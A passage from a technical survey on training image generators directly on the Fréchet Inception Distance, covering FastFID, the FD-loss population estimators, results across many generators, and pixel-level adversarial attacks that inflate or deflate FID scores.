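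The three losses penalize the same error by different amounts. In the earlier example, a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for generated ones. The trace term of the Fréchet distance is $(2-1)^2 = 1$. Dos Santos and colleagues square the difference between the variances, which gives $(4-1)^2 = 9$. Mroueh and colleagues do not subtract the mean when they compute covariances, so their term is $|4-2| = 2$.

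The formulas also behave differently when a generator's images become nearly identical. With squared variances, the gradient for an image is proportional to $(\sigma_g^2 - \sigma_r^2)(x - \mu_g)$, which shrinks to zero as every $x$ approaches the mean. The Fréchet gradient instead contains $(\sigma_r/\sigma_g)(x-\mu_g)$. The ratio grows as fast as the deviation shrinks, so the gradient keeps pushing the images apart. In principle this makes the Fréchet formula better at preventing mode collapse, although dos Santos and colleagues saw no mode collapse in their experiments.

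All three papers could still use FID or the Inception Score as a partly independent check, because none of them trained with the Inception network. The check was weakest for dos Santos and colleagues, whose classifiers had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as Inception. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list McGan and Fréchet-GAN as forerunners of current Fréchet losses, and note that both learned their features from scratch together with the generator. Using FID itself as the loss means fixing the feature network, keeping the full covariance, and losing this check.

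### Adding FID to the discriminator loss

Once FastFID had made the score cheap enough to compute at every step, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added it to the loss of three existing GANs. The discriminator trained as before. The generator's loss became

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{FID}_{128}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$ is the usual loss from the discriminator, $\mathrm{FID}_{128}$ is the FID of the 128 images generated in that step, measured against the statistics of the training set, and $\lambda$ is a scale factor.

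The rescaling is needed because the two terms differ so much in size. A GAN's discriminator loss is typically around one. FID on 128 images is much larger, partly because small samples inflate it, and it is larger still early in training. If the two were simply added, the generator would probably, in effect, train on FID alone. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel the overall scale of a loss, so training depends mainly on the ratio between the two terms. Raising $\lambda$ moves training from an ordinary GAN toward a generator that mostly lowers FID.

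They trained each model three times with FID in the loss and three times without it, and scored it against validation images:

| Model | Dataset | Image size | FID, ordinary loss | FID, with FID in the loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 21.81 | 11.48 | 47% |
| DCGAN | CelebA | 64 × 64 | 15.67 | 11.03 | 30% |
| SAGAN | ImageNet | 128 × 128 | 129.48 | 97.64 | 25% |

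FID fell in all three cases, on datasets as different as faces and the thousand classes of ImageNet. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is large for a field where a new architecture might lower FID by a few points. The ImageNet result means less because a score of 97.64 is still very poor, and a generator that bad can improve in many ways unrelated to the details of the loss.

Scoring against validation images rules out the possibility that the generator only fit quirks of the training set's statistics, since that would not improve its score against new photographs. But the validation score uses the same Inception network as the loss. If the generator has learned to produce patterns that shift Inception's features without looking like anything, the validation score improves just as much as the training score. Detecting that would take a held-out feature network or people looking at the images.

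FID could also fall for an innocent reason. The loss passes information from a classifier trained on over a million photographs into the generator, and the ordinary GANs had no such help. The gap that dos Santos and colleagues found between classifier and autoencoder features suggests that this information is valuable. The table is therefore compatible with the generators trained on FID making better images, exploiting Inception, or both.

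It is also unclear how far the result carries over to stronger generators. Yang and colleagues group this work with Fréchet-GAN, as methods that estimate the distance within a single batch and so become too noisy to scale up. The three GANs here started from much worse scores than modern generators do, and they kept their discriminators.

### Taking the discriminator away

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj also tried the loss on Glow, which has no discriminator. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can compute the exact probability it assigns to any image, so it can train by raising the probability of the training images (their likelihood). When they trained Glow on FID and likelihood together, its images contained visible artifacts. They then trained SNGAN's generator on FID without the discriminator, and it produced artifacts too, although the same architecture had worked with both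 FID and the discriminator's loss.

They hypothesize that the discriminator prevents the artifacts. The Inception network is fixed, so the FID loss never penalizes a pattern that lowers FID without resembling anything in a photograph. A discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest images. Once an artifact becomes common, it makes generated images easy to tell from real ones, so the discriminator learns to detect it and the generator's loss rises.

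This is plausible, but the two failures don't establish it. Removing the discriminator from SNGAN left only a noisy FID estimate from 128 images as the loss. Small batches gave dos Santos and colleagues distorted faces with a method that never had a discriminator, and the distortions went away when the running average improved. The artifacts in SNGAN could have a similar cause. Glow differs from a GAN in its architecture as well as its loss, and its likelihood term might interact badly with FID for other reasons.

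A direct test would keep the generator, the FID loss and the batch size fixed, and vary only the discriminator. One run would train it as usual, another would leave it out, and a third would freeze it when FID enters the loss. A frozen discriminator still pushes the generator towards realistic images but cannot learn to recognise new flaws, so artifacts should return if the hypothesis is right. Adding a discriminator to Glow should remove them. A run without a discriminator but with accurate statistics would show how much of the problem comes from noise. The researchers would also need a way to count artifacts that doesn't rely on FID, such as raters who do not know which model produced each image.

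The earlier papers give mixed evidence. Doan and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce eight clusters of points. Minimizing two other distribution distances directly on the points led to signs of mode collapse, but every method recovered the clusters almost perfectly when it used a discriminator. Minimizing a distance on raw pixels gave blurry digits, and they conjectured that a discriminator is necessary to penalize smooth but unrealistic images. However, those experiments compared raw data, without a feature network.

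The results of dos Santos and colleagues count against a strong version of the hypothesis. They trained generators without a discriminator and still matched or beat the GANs of the day on CIFAR-10. Unlike FID, which uses only the last pooling layer, their loss matched features from every layer of their classifiers, including early layers that respond to edges and textures. A loss may need some term sensitive to fine detail, and a discriminator may be one way to supply it. The 2026 method of Gao and colleagues follows the discriminator approach by adding a feature network that trains against the generator, to reduce the artifacts that fixed networks miss.

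### Dogs with two heads

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj used BigGAN, a large GAN that generates ImageNet images of a requested class, to see how training on FID changes individual images. They took a trained generator and trained two of its layers on FID without a discriminator. They kept a set of latent vectors (the random inputs) fixed so that they could compare each image with its earlier version.

Some images clearly improved. A bird without a beak gained one and a dog without a head gained one, but some dogs ended up with two heads.

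Mathiasen and Hvilshøj explain this by reading the mean term as a count of features, so an extra head lowers the score wherever it appears. The gradient fits this reading well, because the mean term pushes every image equally. A dog that already has a head is pushed towards more head exactly as much as a dog without one.

One might expect the trace term to correct this, since it treats images differently. A small example shows that it can do the opposite. Suppose that one feature counts dog heads:

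| | No head | One head | Two heads | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten real photographs | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Ten generated images | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The real photograph with two heads shows two dogs. Under the map $T$, a headless generated dog has a target of $1 + \frac{0.447}{0.4}(0-0.8) \approx 0.11$ heads, and a normal dog has a target of $1 + \frac{0.447}{0.4}(1-0.8) \approx 1.22$. The push towards a second head is therefore about twice as strong as the push towards a first. If the generator gives one headless dog a head and one normal dog a second head, the two rows match and the distance is zero.

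In this example the generator matches the real photographs without drawing a second dog. The full score can also use the covariance between heads and bodies, which would differ if one body carried both heads, because photographs with two heads usually contain two bodies. This only helps if some of Inception's features respond to heads and bodies separately and the batch is large enough to estimate how they vary together. Inception's features are unlabeled and none of them has to count heads, so the counting explanation is an interpretation of the pictures.

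The BigGAN experiment was also small. Because the latent vectors were fixed, training could improve the images they produced without improving images from new random inputs. Only two layers changed, which limited both how much the generator could improve and how far it could exploit Inception. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj judged the outcome by inspecting 64 samples themselves, without outside raters, so there is no reliable count of how many images got better or worse.

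The beak and the first head do show that FID's gradient can carry useful information about what is missing from a picture, which a purely adversarial pattern would not. The paper concludes only that training on FID can improve a generator's samples, and that it remains unclear when it does.

### Labelling models trained on FID

The experiments made it harder to compare generators fairly by FID. A chart in Hvilshøj's 2021 talk marks the 2019 results of BigGAN and SAGAN alongside the curve for SNGAN, a simpler model, trained with FID in its loss. BigGAN and SAGAN had not been trained on FID. An early version of the FastFID paper describes a more deliberate abuse: training a competitive generator in the ordinary way, then fine-tuning it on FID to claim a state-of-the-art result.

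Mathiasen and Hvilshøj recommended that researchers who train on FID indicate this in the model's name, for example by writing SNGAN<sup>FID</sup> instead of SNGAN. They did not ask researchers to stop training on FID.

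## How was FID optimized at its full sample size?

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj concluded that 128 images per step are enough for training on FID. In all three of their GAN experiments, lowering the FID of 128 images also lowered the FID of 10,000. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues got the opposite result with batches of 1,024 images. They trained pMF-B, a small one-step pixel MeanFlow (pMF) generator, on the FID of each batch, and its FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

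Both results can be right, because the GANs were weak and kept their discriminators, whereas pMF-B was already good and had no other loss to constrain it. Training on an FID estimated from one batch moves a generator in a somewhat wrong direction, which can harm a good generator more than a weak one.

### The pull of a small batch

The pull is easy to calculate in an idealised case, although actual Inception features do not look like this. Suppose the features of real images are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in all 2048 directions, and the generator already matches them perfectly. A batch of 128 images then has the correct total variance of about 2048, but all of it lies in the 127 directions that the batch spans. The variance is therefore about 2048/127 ≈ 16 in each of those directions and zero in the other 1921.

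Along the 127 directions, the batch has a standard deviation of about 4 where the real images have 1, so the loss pushes the images together. The matrix $A$ in the transport map $T$ is about 1/4 there, so each image's target is only a quarter as far from the mean as the image itself. The batch has no variance in the other 1,921 directions, but the loss doesn't push the images apart there, because $A$ can only scale deviations from the batch mean and no image has any along those directions.

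Every new batch spans a different set of 127 directions, so over many steps the generator loses variance in all directions. The batch loss is lowest when the generator's spread has shrunk to about a quarter of the correct value. By then the trace term computed on a batch has fallen from about 3,080 to about 1,920, so the training curve would show steady improvement even though the true FD has risen from 0 to about 1,150.

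The error shrinks as the number of images grows. In the same idealised case, with 1,024 images the loss is lowest at about two thirds of the correct spread. This rises to 95% with 5,000 images and 99.5% with 50,000.

The pull is weaker on real Inception features, because a few directions account for much of the variance and a small batch estimates those fairly well. Yang and colleagues attribute their failed run to noise, because reliably estimating a 2048 by 2048 covariance matrix takes far more than 2048 images and they had 1,024. Noise and the systematic pull probably both contributed, but their effects can't be separated from this run alone.

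The harm from the pull depends on the generator. Even 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs have an FID of about 8 against others from the same source, and this excess must be larger at 1,024 images, probably many times pMF-B's FID of 3.31. Most of the batch loss was therefore excess, and pMF-B could lower it by making its images less varied. SAGAN, with an FID of 129, was so far from real photographs that most of its gradient was probably useful despite the bias.

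The discriminators would also have limited the damage, because a discriminator can learn to recognise images that have drifted towards the average. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj rescaled the FID term, which kept the discriminator's influence comparable.

Their evidence also supports a narrower claim than they made. Each experiment compared training with an FID loss on 128 images to training without one, which shows that a small batch can help but not how much more a large population would have helped. Their BigGAN run, which had no discriminator, came closest to the pMF-B setting, but it provides no FID to compare with 3.84. It also accumulated gradients over ten batches of 100 images, so each batch presumably had its own biased covariance.

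### A large population and a small batch

Yang and colleagues note that a batch of 100,000 would probably eliminate the small-batch problem, but they consider a batch that large rarely practical. Their method, FD-loss, estimates the mean and covariance from a large population and computes gradients only through the current batch. They built two versions, one with a queue and one with a moving average.

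The queue version stores the features of the last $N$ generated images. At each step the generator makes 1,024 new images, the fixed feature network turns them into features, and these replace the oldest 1,024 in the queue. The software then computes $\mu_g$, $\Sigma_g$ and FD over the whole queue. It treats the older features as constants, so gradients flow only through the 1,024 new images, which are about 2% of the queue when $N = 50{,}000$.

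The moving-average version stores no individual features. It keeps only the mean $\mu$ and the second moment $M$, which is the average of $xx^\top$ over the images. At each step it blends the stored values with those of the new batch:

$$\mu_g = \beta\,\mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_g = \beta\,M_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma_g = M_g - \mu_g\mu_g^\top$$

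The decay rate $\beta$ is just below 1. At $\beta = 0.999$, the current batch contributes 0.1% of the statistics, and the contribution of a past batch halves about every 700 steps. The method tracks the second moment $M$ instead of the covariance because second moments from different batches can be averaged. Averaging batch covariances would leave out the differences between the batch means.

The moving average also needs much less memory than a queue. In 32-bit numbers, a queue of 50,000 Inception feature vectors takes about 410 MB, while $\mu$ and $M$ together take about 17 MB for any population size. The saving matters more when the loss uses several feature networks, since each network needs its own queue.

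In both versions, the gradient for one image has the same form as before:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial x} = 2w\,\big(x - T(x)\big)$$

The weight $w$ is $1/N$ for the queue and $(1-\beta)/B$ for the moving average, where $B$ is the batch size. $T$ now comes from the whole population and hardly depends on the current batch. The batch is a random sample of the images that need correcting, so making it smaller adds noise to the gradient but does not pull the images towards their mean. For a perfect generator, $T(x)$ is close to $x$ and the gradients are close to zero, as they should be.

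Neither ingredient was entirely new. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell images apart, already used queues of past features. In 2019, Dos Santos and colleagues combined a running average with gradients through the current batch, but only for the mean and variance of each feature. FD-loss applies the idea to the full covariance and the exact formula used for evaluation.

Two more details keep the training stable. The first is a warm start, in which Yang and colleagues generate 50,000 images with the base generator before training and compute the initial $\mu$ and $M$ from them. For the queue version, they generate $N$ images and fill the queue. Without this, the stored statistics would start meaningless, and at $\beta = 0.999$ about 5% of the initial error would remain after 3,000 steps.

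The other is normalisation. The software divides FD by its own current value plus a small constant, 0.01, and treats the divisor as a constant when it takes the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{FD}}{\mathrm{constant}(\mathrm{FD}) + 0.01}$$

This loss is always close to 1, so its value doesn't measure progress. Its gradient is roughly that of $\log \mathrm{FD}$, so a 10% reduction counts the same whether FD is 3 or 0.8. The normalisation probably matters little with a single feature network, because the optimizer already cancels most of the overall scale. It matters a great deal with several, because the network with the largest FD would otherwise dominate the sum. Real validation photographs have an FD of 1.68 on Inception features, 56.87 on those of ConvNeXt (a newer classifier) and 0.04 on those of MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

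With the moving average, the whole procedure is as follows. Before training:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the features of the real training photographs.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the base generator and store the mean and second moment of their features.

Then, at every step:

1. Draw 1,024 random inputs and generate one image from each.
2. Pass the images through the feature network and collect the features from all the graphics cards.
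3. Compute the mean and second moment of this batch.
4. Blend them with the stored values, treating the stored values as constants, and work out the covariance.
5. Compute FD against the real statistics and divide it by its own value.
6. Backpropagate through the batch to the generator's weights and update them.
7. Store the blended mean and second moment for the next step.

### How many images, and how old?

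A larger population gives a more accurate covariance, but it takes more training steps to fill. Its older images also come from earlier versions of the generator, so their statistics are out of date. Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off by training pMF-B for 50 epochs on Inception features with different settings. Fifty epochs is about 62,500 steps if one epoch means 1.28 million generated images, the number of training images in ImageNet.

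| Estimator | Setting | Average age of images (steps) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | | | 3.31 |
| Current batch only | 1,024 images | 0 | 3.84 |
| Queue | 5,000 images | 2 | 1.05 |
| Queue | 10,000 images | 5 | 0.93 |
| Queue | 50,000 images | 24 | 0.89 |
| Queue | 100,000 images | 49 | 0.93 |
| Queue | 500,000 images | 244 | 1.22 |
| Moving average | $\beta = 0.9$ | 9 | 0.98 |
| Moving average | $\beta = 0.99$ | 99 | 0.84 |
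| Moving average | $\beta = 0.999$ | 999 | 0.81 |
| Moving average | $\beta = 0.9999$ | 9,999 | 0.98 |

The ages are simple arithmetic from the batch size and the settings, not measurements.

Most of the gain from a larger queue comes from the first few thousand images. Training with only 1,024 images for 2,048 features damages the generator. A queue of 5,000 cuts its FID by two thirds, to 1.05, and a queue of 50,000 only lowers it further to 0.89.

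The queue's results get worse again beyond 50,000 images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to staleness, and at 500,000 images their broader score, which covers six feature networks, was already worse than the base generator's. Age alone cannot explain this, because the best moving average has an average age of 999 steps, four times that of the worst queue, and even $\beta = 0.9999$ gives better results than that queue. They argue that the moving average favours recent images. It does give them the largest weights, but its average age is still higher.

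The important difference may be how the two methods weight older images. Suppose the generator's average for some feature is too low and training corrects it. In a queue, images from before the correction count in full until they drop out, so the loss keeps pushing the feature up after the error is gone, and the generator overshoots. A moving average discounts those images a little at every step. In a simplified model with one feature, whose mean moves in proportion to the measured error, overshoots always shrink under a moving average but can grow under a queue that is long compared with the time correction takes. This explanation is a conjecture from that model, and the ablations don't test it.

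The differences among the better settings are small, and a rerun could easily reverse the order of the settings that scored 0.81 and 0.84. It is safer to conclude that the method works over a wide range, from $\beta = 0.9$ to 0.9999. Yang and colleagues used the moving average with $\beta = 0.999$ in the rest of their experiments.

An experiment by another group suggests that the best decay rate also depends on batch size and training length. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained LlamaGen-B, which generates each image as 256 discrete codes, for only 3,000 steps with 32 images per batch. The loss summed FD on three feature networks, including Inception. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.09 at $\beta = 0.999$ but rose to 5.60 at both 0.99 and 0.9999.

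The two failures probably have different causes. At $\beta = 0.99$ with 32 images per step, the moving average is only as accurate as a single sample of about 6,400 images. Recall, roughly the share of real images that have similar generated ones, fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.83 to 0.88. This shift towards more typical, less varied images is expected when the covariance estimate pulls the batch towards its mean. At $\beta = 0.9999$, about 74% of the weight still lay on the warm-start images when training stopped after 3,000 steps, so the loss was largely correcting the errors of the initial generator. Zhang and colleagues ran each setting only once and present the result as a local sensitivity check.

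### Results on nine generators

Yang and colleagues then post-trained nine generators on Inception features for 100 epochs with almost the same settings. The pMF models generate pixels in one step. The iMF (improved MeanFlow) models also take one step, but they generate a compressed image that a separate decoder turns into pixels. The JiT models are diffusion-type generators that normally take 50 steps. Training on FD turned them into one-step generators and required a learning rate ten times as high as for the other models.

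| Generator | Parameters | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 118 million | 3.31 | 0.77 |
| pMF-L | 410 million | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| pMF-H | 935 million | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| iMF-B | 89 million | 3.45 | 0.79 |
| iMF-L | 409 million | 1.93 | 0.75 |
| iMF-XL | 610 million | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| JiT-B | 131 million | 3.71 (50 steps) | 0.76 |
| JiT-L | 459 million | 2.59 (50 steps) | 0.73 |
| JiT-H | 953 million | 1.97 (50 steps) | 0.72 |

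These scores are far below any that researchers had reached by indirect means. Yang and colleagues generated 50,000 images with the official version of each leading ImageNet generator and scored them all the same way. The best, BAR-L, has 1.1 billion parameters, uses about 2,000 network passes per image and scored 1.01. The smallest generator in the table, with 89 million parameters and a single pass, scored 0.79.

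Unlike Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, Yang and colleagues report FID against the training set, whose statistics are also the target of their loss. Their FID of 0.72 is therefore close to a training loss. It shows that the optimization works, but not how much of the gain would carry over to the statistics of new photographs. Real validation photographs score 1.68 on the same scale.

The nine generators also end up with nearly the same FID. Their scores ranged from 1.82 to 3.71 before post-training and from 0.72 to 0.79 afterwards, although the largest generator has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Part of the remaining FID must come from scoring with only 50,000 images, which inflates it. When all the generators score this low, FID can hardly rank them.

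After post-training, the nine generators' precision fell from between 0.78 and 0.81 to 0.75 or 0.76, and their recall rose from between 0.50 and 0.63 to between 0.67 and 0.69. A shrinking batch would cause the opposite changes. The earlier scores suggest images that were typical but too alike, while the later ones are close to those of real validation photographs, which have precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.66. At least by these measures, the generators gained variety, which fits the view that the large population removes the bias.

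### Turning a 50-step generator into a one-step one

The JiT rows are the most surprising because those generators could not make images in one step. JiT-L normally needs 200 network passes per image. It takes 50 steps, its solver calls the network twice per step, and each call requires one pass with the class label and one without. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes images match their class more closely.

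JiT-L was trained to predict a clean image from a noisy one. Pure noise contains no information about which picture to draw, so the prediction with the smallest average error is roughly the mean of all the pictures in the class. Stopping after one pass therefore gives a useless image. The FID was 291.59 for one-step images and 2.59 for 50-step images.

Yang and colleagues treated this broken model as a one-step generator and trained it with FD-loss. They fed it pure noise, took its first prediction as the finished image, and computed FD on these images. For models that predict velocity, they subtracted the prediction from the noise to get the image. With a single pass, JiT-L reached an FID of 0.77 after 50 epochs of training on Inception features and 0.73 after 100 epochs.

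Earlier methods for making such generators faster usually train the one-step model to imitate the multi-step one (distillation) or add a discriminator. FD-loss requires neither, and it doesn't specify which image each noise vector should produce, so the network can learn whichever assignment is easiest.

The Fréchet formula also suits this starting point because it keeps pushing near-identical blurry images apart, whereas a loss on squared variances would barely move them.

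FD-loss pools the images of all 1,000 classes into one mean and one covariance, so it doesn't measure whether an image requested as a goldfish shows a goldfish. The generator presumably still follows its labels because pretraining tied its outputs to them and FD-loss doesn't push it away from them. The converted JiT-L's Inception Score of 293.7 doesn't confirm this, since the score only rewards images that look like some class, requested or not.

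Conversion also worked with other features. JiT-L reached an FID of 6.52 with MAE features alone and 5.10 with SigLIP2, a network trained to match images with text. All versions produced sensible images. Yang and colleagues caution that Inception alone may be too weak a guide for this task and may leave artifacts in the converted models. These models had larger distances in other feature spaces than the 50-step original.

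### Text-to-image generation

To test whether the method extends beyond ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues converted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model with 2.5 billion parameters that normally uses 56 network passes, into a one-step generator. They trained it at 256 by 256 pixels for 15,000 steps of 1,024 images each, with one image per caption and no guidance. The loss combined SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features.

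They made two versions that differ only in the captions and reference images. One used 3 million photographs from the web, and the other used 60,000 polished, illustration-like images generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both converted models still drew recognisable versions of what the prompts asked for. Each also took on the look of its reference set, with the first tending towards realism and the second towards illustration.

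The loss summarizes 3 million photographs with only about 3.3 million distinct numbers, the means and covariances of features from the three networks. These numbers are used to train a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The loss does not use the captions, so the model must retain the link between text and image from pretraining, as it must with the ImageNet classes.

The evidence is only example images, without scores or comparisons by raters, so it shows that the conversion is possible but not how much quality is lost. Prompts for a red hibiscus or a fishing boat test little beyond recognisable content. Prompts that specify counts, positions or written words would be a harder test, because a feature mean and covariance over thousands of unrelated captions do not measure whether any one image follows its caption.

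### Later work by other groups

Zhang and colleagues took FD-loss furthest from its original setting by applying it to autoregressive generators. These generators pick one code after another from a fixed list, and a decoder turns the codes into an image. Picking a code is an all-or-nothing choice, so no gradient passes through it. The researchers therefore use the chosen code in the forward calculation but compute the gradient as if the output were a probability-weighted mixture of codes. This approximation, called a straight-through estimator, makes the gradient somewhat biased.

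They trained with only 16 images per step for 100,000 steps, again with $\beta = 0.999$ and the three feature networks. FID fell in all eight generators:

| Generator | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-B | 5.30 | 2.58 |
| LlamaGen-L | 4.41 | 1.45 |
| TiTok-L-32 | 2.76 | 2.22 |
| TiTok-B-64 | 2.42 | 1.43 |
| GigaTok-S-S | 4.46 | 2.56 |
| VAR-d16 | 3.32 | 1.88 |
| VAR-d20 | 2.57 | 1.63 |
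| VAR-d24 | 2.15 | 1.51 |

A batch of 16 images has at most 15 directions of variation out of 2,048, far fewer than in the batches of 1,024 that damaged pMF-B. These generators improved anyway, so the size of the population must matter much more than the number of images that carry gradients. Their scores are still higher than the 0.72 to 0.79 of the one-step generators, perhaps partly because the gradient is approximate and partly because they were trained less. Each run generated 1.6 million images for the gradient, compared with about 128 million over 100 epochs in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

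Zhang and colleagues also found that FD-loss can make autoregressive generators much worse. These generators usually learn by predicting each code from the correct preceding codes of a real image, which is called teacher forcing. When FD-loss was computed on images made this way, the FID of LlamaGen-B rose from 5.30 to 14.31 and that of VAR-d16 from 3.32 to 43.07. The loss was correcting images that the generator produces only with help from real ones, whereas at generation time it has to continue from its own earlier codes. They fixed this by first letting the generator produce a full set of codes by itself, without gradients, and then recomputing its predictions from those codes with gradients. With this change, the same short runs lowered FID to 4.09 and 3.14. Post-training on FD therefore requires images generated the same way as when the model is used, which is automatic for a one-step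 generator but takes extra work for others.

*Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses FD-loss as an optional last stage after distilling one-step generators from a slower model. It follows the same recipe at a smaller scale, with three feature networks, $\beta = 0.999$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 20,000 steps and an effective batch of 32, reached by accumulating gradients over smaller batches. Accumulation works because the smaller batches share nearly the same $T$.

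The main criticism is about continued training. Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its distance on those features fell by another 29.4%, while its distance on the features of CLIP, a network not used in the loss, rose by 8.5%. Yang and colleagues' longer runs lasted about 125,000 steps.

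## Can FID be changed by altering pixels alone?

Training a generator on FID changes its weights and all its images at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a lower score comes from better pictures. A simpler experiment is to keep the generator fixed, backpropagate FID through Inception to the pixels, and edit the images directly with gradient descent to lower the score.

Shane Barratt and Rishi Sharma first changed the older Inception Score by altering pixels alone. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, they edited a GAN's images until the score was nearly perfect. When Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score, they had warned that optimizing it directly would produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network responds to them wrongly. In 2020, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj knew of no such attack on FID, and they presented one in the first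 version of their FastFID paper.

Attacks on FID have three goals. One is to give good photographs a bad score, which shows that FID is fragile but doesn't help a developer. Another is to give meaningless images a good score, which would fool only someone who never looked at them. The third, which a developer would need in order to cheat, is to improve the score of a generator's images without visibly changing them.

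### Photographs with terrible scores

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj adjusted the pixels of 64 celebrity faces from CelebA for 200 steps to raise the FID of the batch. The only constraint was that pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. The images still looked like faces, but their FID reached 9901.1, about 21 times worse than the 463.9 that a batch of 64 random noise images scored against the same collection.

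Almost none of this is due to the small batch. Computing FID on only 64 images overestimates it even for perfect images, but probably by about a hundred points, which is negligible next to 9,901.

The experiment set no limit on how far a pixel could move. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, added one. For each photograph $x_r$ they looked for the change $\delta$ that moves its Inception features $\phi$ as far as possible:

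$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\phi(x_r) - \phi(x_r + \delta)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } j$$

They started from a random $\delta$ and took 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which moves any value that has overshot the limit back to it after each step. They then computed the FID between the original photographs and the altered ones:

| Largest change per pixel ($\epsilon$) | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, ImageNet |
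|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.005 | 142.45 | 3,013.33 |
| 0.01 | 473.19 | 7,929.01 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 in a pixel's value is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which is too small for people to see. The ImageNet score probably rises more than the CIFAR-10 score because ImageNet images, at 224 by 224 pixels, have 49 times as many pixels, and each pixel's small change adds to the effect.

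Moving each image's features a long way does not guarantee a high FID. Suppose two photographs have a single feature with values 0 and 2, and an attack swaps the values. Each photograph's feature moves by 2, but the set's mean and variance are unchanged, so the FD between the original and altered sets is zero. Alfarra and colleagues expected their objective to raise FID indirectly, through the mean term, which grows only if the images' features shift in a shared direction. This is likely with Inception, because its features can't fall below zero, so a long move has to be mostly upwards.

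Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, attacked the statistics of the set directly. They worked through 50,000 images in batches of 64, pushing each batch's mean, covariance or both away from those of the ImageNet training set. They used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. No pixel changed by more than 0.25%, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file. They did this to images from BigGAN and to real validation photographs, and scored all 50,000 images of each kind together:

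| Statistic attacked | FID, BigGAN images | FID, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 3.7 |
| Mean | 154.2 | 46.6 |
| Covariance | 125.7 | 113.0 |
| Mean and covariance | 177.6 | 106.9 |

The scores use the standard 50,000 images, so a small sample can't explain them. After the attack on the covariance, the real photographs had an FID about twice as high as BigGAN's unaltered images.

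FID can rise without an attacker, simply because images are saved as JPEGs, a format that discards detail people barely notice. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) compared photographs from FFHQ, a collection of high-resolution face photographs, with JPEG copies saved at 256 by 256 pixels. At the default quality setting of 75, the copies had an FID of about 21 against the originals. StyleGAN2, one of the strongest GANs at the time, scored around 3 on the same dataset, so by this measure its generated faces were closer to the real photographs than the JPEG copies were.

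Resizing has a similar effect. Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and software libraries shrink larger images to that size differently. Some average over enough neighbouring pixels, while others skip pixels and leave jagged edges. When Parmar and colleagues shrank the same photographs with one library of each kind, the FID between the two sets was about 4.3. Recent methods typically differed by less than 1 on FFHQ, so the choice of library could easily reverse a ranking.

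### Noise that scores like photographs

For the opposite attack, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj started from 64 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels for 500 steps to lower the batch's FID. Their only constraint on the pixel values was a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. FID fell from 463.9 to 42.6, and the images still looked like noise. The FID curves computed against 190,000 training faces and 10,000 validation faces overlap, so the improvement did not come merely from fitting peculiarities of the training photographs.

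The score of 42.6 can't be compared with published scores, because a batch of 64 images leaves most feature directions without any variance, which inflates the score. The line that Mathiasen and Hvilshøj fitted for their DCGAN gives a rough comparison. On that line, a perfect score at 10,000 images corresponds to about 50 at 128 images, and a batch of 64 should score higher still. The noise therefore probably scored better than 64 randomly chosen photographs of faces would have.

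Noise can get a lower FID than photographs because gradient descent optimizes the 64 images as a group to match the statistics of the real images, while a random sample of photographs is not optimized to match them.

A larger set of such noise would not necessarily score worse. If somebody repeated the attack on fresh noise until they had 10,000 images, and every batch reached 42.6, the pooled FID could be at most about 42.6. FD is the smallest mean squared distance needed to move one cloud onto another. Moving each batch onto the real cloud separately is one way to move the whole collection, and its mean squared distance is the average of the batch scores. The pooled score would probably be lower, because different batches would cover different directions. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj also expected the score to fall with more images, but they did not run the larger experiment.

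Alfarra and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every noise image a real photograph to imitate. Starting from random noise, they took 100 gradient steps on

$$\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_r)\|$$

with no limit on the change, since the starting image had nothing worth preserving. The resulting images looked like noise to people, but their features were very close to those of photographs. Against the photographs they imitated, the noise images had an FID of 9.94 on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on ImageNet.

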